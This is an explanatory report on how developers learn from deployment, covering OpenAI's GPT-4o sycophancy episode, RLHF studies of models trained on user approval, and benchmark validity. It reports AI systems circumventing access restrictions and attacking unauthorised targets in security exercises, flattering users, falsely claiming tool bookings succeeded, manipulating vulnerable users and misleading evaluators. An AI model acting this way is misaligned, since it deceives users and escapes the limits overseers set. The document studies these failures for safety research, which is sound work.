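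The simulation was less convincing this time. The judge mistook simulated runs for real ones 42.6% of the time, and Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. This awareness doesn't seem to explain why Astra behaved better, because Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol when OpenAI left out every task where either model had shown it.

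### Tests built from incidents

A single incident sometimes shows that a whole type of test is missing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone on a problem for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, it sometimes worked around restrictions on what it could access, whereas earlier models had usually stopped. Existing tests had missed this behaviour, partly because each step could look acceptable even when the whole sequence was not.

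OpenAI paused access to the model and wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that examines the model's whole sequence of actions and can pause its work. It then restored limited access. The company reports that improving the model's results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use, and that it saw no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the first several weeks.

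Developers would hope to find this link between a test and later behaviour, but the evidence for it is thin. OpenAI gives no figures for how much the model's behaviour improved, and it changed the training, the monitoring and users' controls at about the same time. It also replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved, which tested the new safeguards more than the model. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the ones they missed were all of low severity.

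OpenAI built a test after a later incident in which earlier models had acted outside their assigned task during very difficult cybersecurity exercises. The test gives a model similar exercises with a tempting shortcut through a system it has no permission to attack. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI did not build training tasks to match this test, although it did penalize cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks. Astra's result is therefore better evidence of how it would behave outside the test than if the model had practised on similar traps.

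A different test of the same weakness gave a less reassuring result. The UK government's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated security exercises where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in two of 500 when they ruled out using it more explicitly. Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated, so it might have behaved differently with real targets. Still, the result supports OpenAI's warning that a zero on its own test doesn't show that Astra will respect every boundary.

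*OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, an outside commentary on the July post, argues that learning from deployment can work if developers use each failure to find the underlying problem, but is dangerous if they only patch one failure after another. Developers can't tell which they have done from a test based on past incidents, because a model may pass it either way. They need to test the model on new situations that its training did not cover, preferably written by someone else.

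### Consent, privacy and access for outsiders

Learning from deployment requires a person or program to read users' conversations. For the studies of ChatGPT, OpenAI used only conversations from users whose settings allowed it to use their data to improve its models. In the replay study, it also automatically removed account identifiers and other identifying information before the analysis, and published only totals and statistical comparisons. Allowing data use through a general setting is weaker consent than agreeing to a particular study.

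These protections also limit what researchers can learn. Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats, business accounts, the API and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files. People who refuse to share their data may also ask about different things, such as health or legal trouble. The main replay study omits the paying API customers who were central to OpenAI's 2022 argument, so the company still depends on those customers to report faults in their own products.

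Outsiders usually can't see private conversations, so they can't check a developer's claims about real use or look for faults the developer missed. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a public substitute called WildChat. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and explicitly agreed to release their anonymized chats.

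The researchers replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with newer models and compared the results with fault rates in real use. In Williams and colleagues' comparison, forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate of a fault 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside auditor could use WildChat to tell common faults from rare ones, but it isn't reliable enough for choosing between two similar models.

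Public conversations also allow comparisons between companies, which can't share their users' private data with one another. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies respond to 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to identify any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had published results from Petri, a tool from Anthropic that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two methods ranked them almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.97). Ordinary chats may reveal something about how models behave when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect everyday faults. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. They also acknowledge that GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, may favour other OpenAI models.

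Forecasts based on WildChat were much less accurate for agent-related faults, such as lying about tools or misreporting finished work, with errors about 37 times larger than for other faults. About two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll want AI companies to help build newer public collections, with users' consent, that include long tasks and tool use. Until those exist, outsiders will have less evidence about the most autonomous systems than about others.

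## Can feedback from users mislead developers?

Feedback from users can mislead developers, because people rate how much a response pleases them and often can't tell whether it is true. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, after training it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people so much that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. Telling users what pleases them instead of what is true or good for them is called sycophancy.

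### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI explained the episode in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* on 29 April 2025 and a much fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, all focused on personality and helpfulness. For each one, it tested many small training changes separately and then combined them. Reinforcement learning used several reward signals, including whether a response was correct, whether it was safe and whether users liked it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

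A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores a candid response one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering one two points higher. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the main signal 1 − w, flattery earns more when 2w > 1 − w, which means when w is above one third. At a weight of 30% training favours candour, and at 40% it favours flattery. (These numbers are invented. OpenAI's posts don't give the real weights.)

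Before release, the results of offline tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, comparing ratings and usage from a small number of users who got the new model with those from other users. The users who got the new model seemed to like it. The safety tests focused mainly on harm by malicious users, and none of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. The only warning in OpenAI's account came from expert testers who chat with each model before launch. Some of them worried about the new model's tone and style, and some felt that its behaviour was "slightly off".

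OpenAI therefore had to choose between good numbers and a few people's unease. It chose the numbers, and later called this the wrong decision.

According to The Decoder's summary of a *New York Times* investigation, the new version, known internally as HH, won the A/B tests because users came back more often, but the team responsible for the model's tone found it too sycophantic and advised against releasing it. This warning is more explicit than the one in OpenAI's post, which states that hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. In both accounts, the user data looked good, but people who had talked with the model at length had doubts.

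The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. Users soon posted examples of absurd praise, and Willison (2025) pointed to one in which ChatGPT called a ridiculous business idea genius. OpenAI also found that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

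Ratings from real users went into the training and helped cause the fault, and a trial with real users supported the release. Other users then exposed the problem within two days. The difference probably lies in what each kind of feedback can express. A thumbs-up applies to one response, and one compliment is pleasant. Someone who has received 20 compliments in a row can describe the pattern in a written complaint, but not by rating a single response. OpenAI's first post partly supports this explanation. In it, the company attributes the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and paying too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

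OpenAI promised to treat behavioural faults, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. Experts told Fortune (2025) that the problem affected the whole industry and had no easy fix.

### What ratings leave out

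*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists several reasons why user ratings are flawed. People like responses that confirm their views. They rate a response immediately, although bad advice may take months to do harm. They can't see everything a model does, so they may rate it highly for a booking it never made. Some may reward bad behaviour on purpose.

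Most people don't rate responses at all, which creates a further problem. Let s be the share of users who are satisfied, a the chance that a satisfied user leaves a rating, and b the chance that a dissatisfied one does. If everyone who votes votes honestly, the share of thumbs-up among the ratings is

s·a / (s·a + (1 − s)·b)

Suppose 80% of users are satisfied and 2% of those leave a rating. If most dissatisfied users just close the window and only 1% leave a rating, 89% of the ratings are positive. If they are angry and 10% leave a rating, only 44% are positive, although the model is just as good. A developer can still use ratings to compare two models as long as the share of satisfied users who leave a rating is the same for both models, and so is the share of dissatisfied users who do. But an update that makes dissatisfied users give up instead of complaining will raise the score.

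A small group of users can write most of the complaints developers receive. Written complaints can therefore describe a fault accurately but reveal little about how many people it affects.

### When does training amplify flattery?

Flawed ratings don't always make a model more sycophantic. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when they do. Take a request in which the user states a false belief, and let p be the share of the starting model's responses that agree with it. Using the formula for the best RLHF solution given earlier, let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing responses and m₀ the average over those that correct the user. After training, the share that agree is

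p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

This is higher than p only if m₁ is greater than m₀. If the starting model never agrees with the false belief, p stays at zero, so a model that assigns high probability to the correct facts has some protection.

A reward that favours corrections on average can still produce more flattery under strong training. In an invented example, a model starts by agreeing 20% of the time. Every correction earns a reward of 1. Nine tenths of the agreeing responses earn 0, but the other tenth are charming enough to earn 3, so agreeing responses average only 0.3.

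| Strength of training | Responses that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Weak (β = 2) | 17% |
| Medium (β = 1) | 21% |
| Strong (β = 0.5) | 58% |

Stronger training increasingly selects the few false answers that users find appealing, much as in the overoptimisation described earlier. A developer who stopped after weak training would miss this and conclude that the reward was safe. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its starting level.

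In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined how strongly real preferences favour agreement, using three collections of human comparisons. An AI judge rated how far each response validated the user's claim, and whether the claim deserved it. The gap below is the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable response, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

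| Collection | Who compared the responses | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers acting as users | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors voting on their own requests | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it is reasonable, since a response should agree with a user who is right. But visitors to Chatbot Arena strongly preferred agreement when they were morally in the wrong. They were the only one of the three groups rating help with their own requests, and their ratings are the most like ChatGPT's thumbs ratings, so the study gives some support to OpenAI's explanation.

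Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that putting a matching profile of the user before a request raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models. In 2025 OpenAI suspected that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

Preference training is probably not the main source of sycophancy in every model. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reports results from three sycophancy tests on three open models at each stage of training. In all nine comparisons, the model's sycophancy score after training only on demonstrations was at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four cases, by an average of 4.2 points. One of the largest increases came after preference training, when OLMo 3's tendency to echo users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% in a final stage that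 used automatically checked rewards.

These models learned from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, so the result doesn't show how ratings from a live product would have affected them. But it suggests that a developer who stopped using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would still have a sycophantic model. Base models may be sycophantic too, though *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that an early finding of sycophancy in base models didn't hold for OpenAI's.

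### Experiments on training for approval

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams and colleagues published experiments on what happens when a model is trained much harder to win users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users. The simulated users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained the model on those ratings and repeated the cycle.

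Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the model badly when it mentioned the error, so it learned to say falsely that the booking had succeeded or to suggest the trip was a bad idea. In another, users wanted support for something harmful, such as taking drugs, and the model learned to encourage them.

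The researchers first assumed that every user would reward such responses, which is unrealistic. They then made only 2% of the therapy users vulnerable in this way, describing them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage these users and gave the other 98% appropriate advice. Making vulnerable users rare didn't protect them, because a model can learn a separate response for each kind of user it can recognise, and treating the others well doesn't reduce the reward from exploiting the vulnerable ones.

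Standard tests barely detected the harm. Training often left scores on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks unchanged, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, the differences in scores disappeared. Adding safety data, even as 75% of the training set, did little to reduce the harm but improved the benchmark scores. Using GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, though, the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

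No real people took part, and some of the simulated ratings were implausible, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. The experiments show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it would in a real product. The GPT-4o update was much milder, and people noticed it quickly partly because it affected users in general.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used real people as evaluators. They had three minutes to judge an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a program. After RLHF, the models were barely more accurate, but people approved their work more often. The table shows how often people accepted a wrong output.

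| Task and training reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward model from Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers. They also wrote tangled programs that passed the few tests people thought to run.

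In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind these figures and reported serious flaws. The training software had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but not for being right. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems and switched to a newer model, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

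The critics reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. In the programming setting, the software cut off about a third of the prompts, but nobody has shown that the result would disappear with complete prompts. Wen and colleagues' numbers are therefore poor evidence about ordinary RLHF. They may be better evidence about training with graders who lack the facts, as many users do when they ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject. The critics accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products trained on users' ratings.

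### GPT-5 and the users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) reports that users had little notice and no way to opt out, and that many then wrote as if they had lost a partner or companion. They organised under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI soon restored access for paying users.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) used posts on X to identify two reasons why users resisted losing GPT-4o. Some had built their work around the model, and others had formed an emotional bond with it. The paper also found that taking away the choice of model helped turn individual complaints into a collective protest. Users could have reacted this way even if GPT-5 were better, because a better model can still break someone's routine and a person can reasonably object to losing a choice.

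In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested the complaint that newer models had "lost their empathy". They wrote 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, panic and self-harm, and ran each one five times with each model. An AI judge scored every response from 1 to 10.

| Quality | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
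| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |

The difference in empathy could easily be due to chance, but the other two differences were statistically significant. In a conversation with a minor about self-harm, GPT-4o scored as low as 3.6 in the early turns for recognising the crisis, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8.

Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in safety behaviour for a loss of empathy, but their study can't establish that. They compared GPT-4o with the smallest GPT-5 model, scored the responses with their own company's tool, and didn't ask users what they felt. The average empathy scores were all close to 9, so the scale may also have been too coarse to register a difference in warmth. Sheahan's mood-based analysis of real conversations, described earlier, found a change of tone. Users were probably right that something had changed, whether or not it made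 the model worse.

Some of what users missed about GPT-4o may conflict with accuracy. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that such training raised error rates by 7.6 points on ordinary prompts and by 11.0 points when the user stated a belief. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-4o's remaining users disliked the guardrails in GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had added partly to discourage the kind of relationship these users had with GPT-4o.

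A blind comparison could separate some of these explanations. If people preferred GPT-4o's responses without knowing which model wrote them, they would be responding to the writing rather than to the name or the loss of choice. Developers would still need to check whether the preferred responses were accurate and left people better off, because a preference for flattery would also show up in a blind test.

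OpenAI (2026) eventually treated the complaints as useful information about users' tastes. Some paying users had said they needed GPT-4o for creative ideas and preferred its warmth, and the company says this feedback shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users can now choose a style such as "Friendly" and adjust warmth and enthusiasm. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, or about 100,000 people by Fortune's estimate. That share doesn't measure how many people had preferred it in August, since some may have adapted or left.

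The request for help with creative ideas resembles what InstructGPT's customers reported in 2022. In 2026, benchmarks apparently still missed some of the problems users noticed. In its release notes for GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI describes problems of tone, relevance and conversational flow that "don't always show up in benchmarks", and credits users' feedback for the improvements.

### The case for and against learning from deployment

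Supporters of learning from deployment argue that laboratory tests can't reveal every fault. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI concluded that its tests would sometimes lag behind what it learned from actual use. The company had seen people ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than a year earlier, so a test based on older use would have given that subject little weight.

This is a strong argument for monitoring models after release, but a weaker defence of this particular release. Researchers had documented sycophancy by 2022, and OpenAI's own staff had discussed it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that in March 2025, a month before the update, the company's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who described incredible conversations with ChatGPT. In April, OpenAI restored the March version,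 which, according to The Decoder, also had problems with sycophancy.

Critics also object that developers learn from mistakes that harm users. The Decoder reports that the *New York Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Not all the cases concern the April update, and the count can't show how many of the crises would have happened anyway. But restoring an old model, which a company can do in a day, can't reverse a death. OpenAI hadn't announced the update beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle, so users didn't know the model had changed. Trials with volunteers would partly address this objection, though the volunteers may not include the people most at risk.

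The other objection is that lessons from today's models may not apply to more capable ones. OpenAI conceded much of this in its August 2022 post on alignment research, which also reported the complaints about creativity. It wrote that aligning the models in its API was much easier than aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, partly because the deployed models weren't smarter than people. It did not expect RLHF to be enough to align AGI. It also warned that models might learn to tell evaluators "what they want to hear", which is close to what GPT-4o did less than three years later.

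OpenAI hoped to use AI to help people evaluate other AI on harder tasks, but acknowledged that this could amplify even subtle biases in the assistant. Williams and colleagues' booking experiment is a small example of this difficulty, since an AI filter removed the obvious lie but left subtler manipulation. In its 2022 post, OpenAI expected progress towards AGI to be fairly continuous, which would give developers time to adapt, but warned that after a sudden jump, most lessons from models like InstructGPT might not be directly useful. It also said that the least capable models able to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned, in which case user complaints after release would come too late.

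## Can benchmarks be made to predict usefulness?

Benchmark scores show fairly well which models are stronger overall, but are much less reliable for choosing between models of similar strength. Researchers have tried to improve benchmarks by reweighting old questions, by taking tasks and marking criteria from real conversations, and by grading professional work. An organisation that has narrowed its choice to two models can often learn more from testing them on a few hundred of its own tasks than from benchmark scores.

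### The case for benchmarks

A model that does well on one test usually does well on others. Epoch AI compared benchmarks in pairs using rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests rank the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one order reverses the other. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for tests in different categories. So a model that is far ahead on science questions will probably also be ahead on work the test doesn't cover.

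The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many such results into one number per model. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a model's expected score on a benchmark as

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. Epoch estimates all three from the scores alone, and sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch can then compare models tested on different benchmarks, much as exam boards compare students who took exams of different difficulty.

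Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason before answering. According to the formula, a 14-point gain from 140 to 154 would raise a model's result from 25% to about 86% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to about 67% on WeirdML, which has the same difficulty but a gentler slope.

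The index draws on 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. It uses each model's highest score across settings, so a user who keeps the default setting may get worse results. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the distances between points depend on modelling assumptions, as they do for IQ. The index can therefore show that models are improving, but not that each 14-point gain is equally large in practice.

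Scores on different tests may also agree partly because developers train models for many kinds of task at once. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a single weighted sum of the scores captured about half of the variation between models. A second, barely significant sum was high for models that were good at agent tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five highest were all Anthropic's Claude models. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence that developers have to work on each ability separately. If so, a high index is weaker evidence of how well a model will do unusual work that no developer has trained for.

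### Why the correlation fades among the best models

Suppose a test has a correlation of ρ with usefulness across all models, but a buyer considers only the few best. Let u be the spread of scores among those few, as a fraction of the spread among all models. If the relationship is a straight line with equal scatter everywhere, the correlation among the few is

ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

For a test with an excellent overall correlation of 0.9, this gives:

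| Spread among the models considered | 100% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with usefulness | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.20 |

As the differences between models shrink, the scatter stays the same size, so it has more influence on how they rank. Epoch warns of this in its own data. METR's test of the length of tasks models can complete covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order.

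The scores OpenAI published when it launched GPT-6 Astra show how much leading models' results can differ from test to test. The Artificial Analysis index combines several tests, Terminal-Bench tests agents on tasks done through a computer's command line, and DeepSWE is the coding benchmark described earlier.

| Model | Artificial Analysis index | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | DeepSWE v1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
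| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 55.8% | 67.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 | 52.6% | 73.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.1 | 44.5% | 69.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 57.9% | 74.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 37.3% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 58.7 | 19.1% | 73.8% |

The index has a rank correlation of 0.66 with Terminal-Bench and −0.60 with DeepSWE, and the correlation between the two coding tests is only 0.03. Six models are too few for a reliable estimate, and four of the DeepSWE scores are within 1.4 points of one another. But a buyer who looked only at DeepSWE would think Gemini 3.8 Flash is almost as good as Astra, while it is far behind on Terminal-Bench. The scores may also change. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reported that OpenAI changed several of them after first publishing the announcement.

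### Reweighting existing questions

Most benchmarks count every question equally, although some questions may say more than others about what users like. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, tried to learn better weights. Each model i has a list of marks x_i, one for each question, and its new score is the weighted sum s_i = w·x_i. The researchers chose the weights w to minimise

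Σ log(1 + e^−(s_i − s_j))

over all pairs in which model i is preferred to model j. A pair adds little to this total when the preferred model is well ahead, and a lot when it is behind. Questions that preferred models tend to get right therefore gain weight. (The same formula trains the reward models in RLHF.)

The researchers used the results of more than 4,000 open models on 21,065 questions from five benchmarks, mostly about reasoning, mathematics and knowledge. They learned the weights from smaller models and tested them on models with at least 70 billion parameters. The table shows the rank correlation between each score and the preferences it was meant to predict. Those preferences came from the reward models ArmoRM, GPT2 and DPA.

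| Preference | Equal weights | Best single task | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (ArmoRM) | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Helpfulness (GPT2) | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Honesty (ArmoRM) | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Honesty (DPA) | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

For the first preference, the learned weights ranked 78% of model pairs correctly, compared with 54% for equal weights and 50% for guessing. Even one well-chosen task out of 52 did better than the whole collection, so a small test can track a preference better than a broad average.

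However, the responses, which came from a separate test of following instructions, were scored by reward models rather than people. These reward models had learned from earlier human or GPT-4 preferences. The result shows that reweighting can reproduce a reward model's ratings, which Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge may not capture the full range of human preferences. Reweighting also did poorly with the GPT2 reward model, whose ratings were almost unrelated to the original scores, and it can't measure a quality that none of the questions test.

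The method's main drawback is how much data it needs. It took about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions to work well, though selecting the most informative questions first reduced the number of questions to 1,500. As few as 20 models could be enough, but the researchers identified the right 20 only in hindsight and failed when they tried to pick them in advance. An organisation that already has reliable preference rankings for 1,000 models may also not need a benchmark, though the best reason to have one is that it could rank new models without asking people again.

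### Tests built from users' own words

WildBench replaces invented questions with difficult requests from WildChat, the public collection of conversations described earlier. This brings the tasks closer to real use, but a language model writes the checklist for marking each response, using only the user's request. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* that the checklist therefore reflects a model's idea of what the user wanted. More than 70% of WildBench's items also have only one user message, so they leave out the corrections and clarifications that often reveal what people want.

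Li and colleagues built a test, ExpectBench, from those later messages. If someone asked for a travel plan and then wrote that it had to be cheaper, the criteria for the original request include a low price. Starting from 4.8 million interactions, the researchers produced 12,000 requests in nine languages, with an average of 2.91 expectations each. They used half for training and half for testing.

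GPT-4o, the AI judge, rates how well a response meets each expectation on a scale from 1 to 5. On 283 expectations, its ratings had a correlation of 0.963 with human annotators' ratings, which suggests that an AI judge can do well once someone has spelled out what the user wanted.

GPT-4o also scored highest of the six models tested, at 2.72 out of 5. The others, all small open models, scored between 2.00 and 2.69. They did best on coherence and consistency and worst on versatility, compliance with the user's constraints and practicality. When the researchers asked models to predict the expectations from the first message alone, the best model covered only about 40% of them, even with ten guesses.

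These scores probably understate how well the models do in ordinary use. ExpectBench includes only conversations in which the user later asked for something the first response lacked, so it leaves out users who got what they wanted and left. Some expectations may also have been impossible to guess, or have occurred to the user only after reading the response. The test is better suited to comparing models than to estimating how often people are satisfied. The published results don't include the leading models of 2026.

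Li and colleagues also trained a small add-on that passes a signal about likely expectations to the main model. It raised one model's score from 2.17 to 2.37 and another's from 2.39 to 2.50. The gains were modest but required no change to the main models.

### Grading professional work

In *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), OpenAI introduced GDPval, a benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations in the sectors that contribute most to US GDP. The average task takes an experienced professional seven hours, and expert graders compare the model's result with a professional's without knowing which is which. According to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest in the first results, doing at least as well as the professional on 47.6% of 220 tasks.

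Scores rose quickly. In April 2026, OpenAI reported these shares of wins and ties:

| Model | At least as good as the professional |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

If these scores also come from 220 tasks, each has a margin of error of about 5 points or more, so GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.4 could easily be due to chance.

GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on most GDPval tasks but rarely did so on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The two tests contain different work, and what counts as an "average" professional task evidently depends heavily on who collects the tasks. The type of file matters too. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of the time on PowerPoint files but 14% on plain text.

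A model's rank can also depend on the grading criterion. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, has a benchmark of complex office projects called AA-Briefcase. In July, graders found GPT-5.6 Sol's files the most attractive of any model's, but Sol met 42% of the requirements in the rubric, while Claude Fable 5 met 56%.

Stricter scoring rules lower scores. On GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about long professional documents, a model gets credit for a task only if it meets every criterion. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a best score of 33.2%, for GPT-6 Astra. A model that met each of 13 independent criteria 92% of the time in a hypothetical task would pass only about a third of attempts. Requiring every criterion suits a contract in which any error is costly, but it is too harsh for a first draft that someone will edit.

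SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, limited its benchmark GDPx to 11 fields where it expects the strongest models to matter most, including chip design, finance and law, and left out much of the economy. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes 206 tasks made with 14 specialised data companies. When the benchmark came out at the start of November 2026, the best score was 12%. By 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 19.3%, Claude Fable 5.2 16.4% and Gemini 4 Carbon 10.9%.

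If every task counts equally, Astra's lead is about six tasks. Kan and colleagues also found Astra bad at software engineering, so a firm that wants a coding assistant shouldn't rely on its overall rank. Safety filters lower some models' scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, so Kan and colleagues published a second ranking without those fields. The first ranking, which includes refusals, is more useful to a biologist, because even a capable model doesn't help if its filter blocks the request.

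Kan and colleagues argue that GDPx captures true ability, and that praise on social media mostly reflects how pleasant a model is to work with. They also call OpenAI's latest models "extremely unpleasant to work with". That unpleasantness may not matter much when a model completes a task alone, but it could matter to someone who works with it all day.

### Measuring what changes for the person

All the tests so far grade what a model produces. In May 2026, Mondal and Bhardwaj proposed a formula and a procedure for measuring utility in their stricter sense, as a change in what a person can do. Let C(u, G, D, t) be the capability of a person u to reach a goal G in setting D at time t. It is a list of measurements, such as speed, accuracy and how much the person remembers later. The utility of an AI system is

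U = C_after − C_before

The "before" value can be either the person's capability before they started using the system or their current capability without it, and the choice can change the answer. Suppose a programmer finishes 10 tasks a week before getting an AI assistant. Six months later, the programmer finishes 13 with the assistant but only 9 without it. The assistant now adds 4 tasks a week, but output has risen by only 3 because the programmer's own ability has fallen by 1. An evaluation that reported only the 4 would count the lost skill as a benefit of the assistant.

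The proposal has four stages:

1. List the people affected and what each group wants to achieve.
2. Decide which capabilities matter to each group and how to measure them.
3. Predict how using the system could change those capabilities, for example through lost practice or too much trust in its answers.
4. Measure the changes over time and report them for each group.

The last stage includes comparing people alone, the AI alone and people with the AI. In the hypothetical company with 5,000 engineers, the resulting utilities, which are invented, are +0.4 for senior engineers, −0.3 for junior engineers and −0.5 for security review. Mondal and Bhardwaj allow a weighted total for making decisions but warn that it can hide harm to one group. They have not yet tested the whole method in a real organisation.

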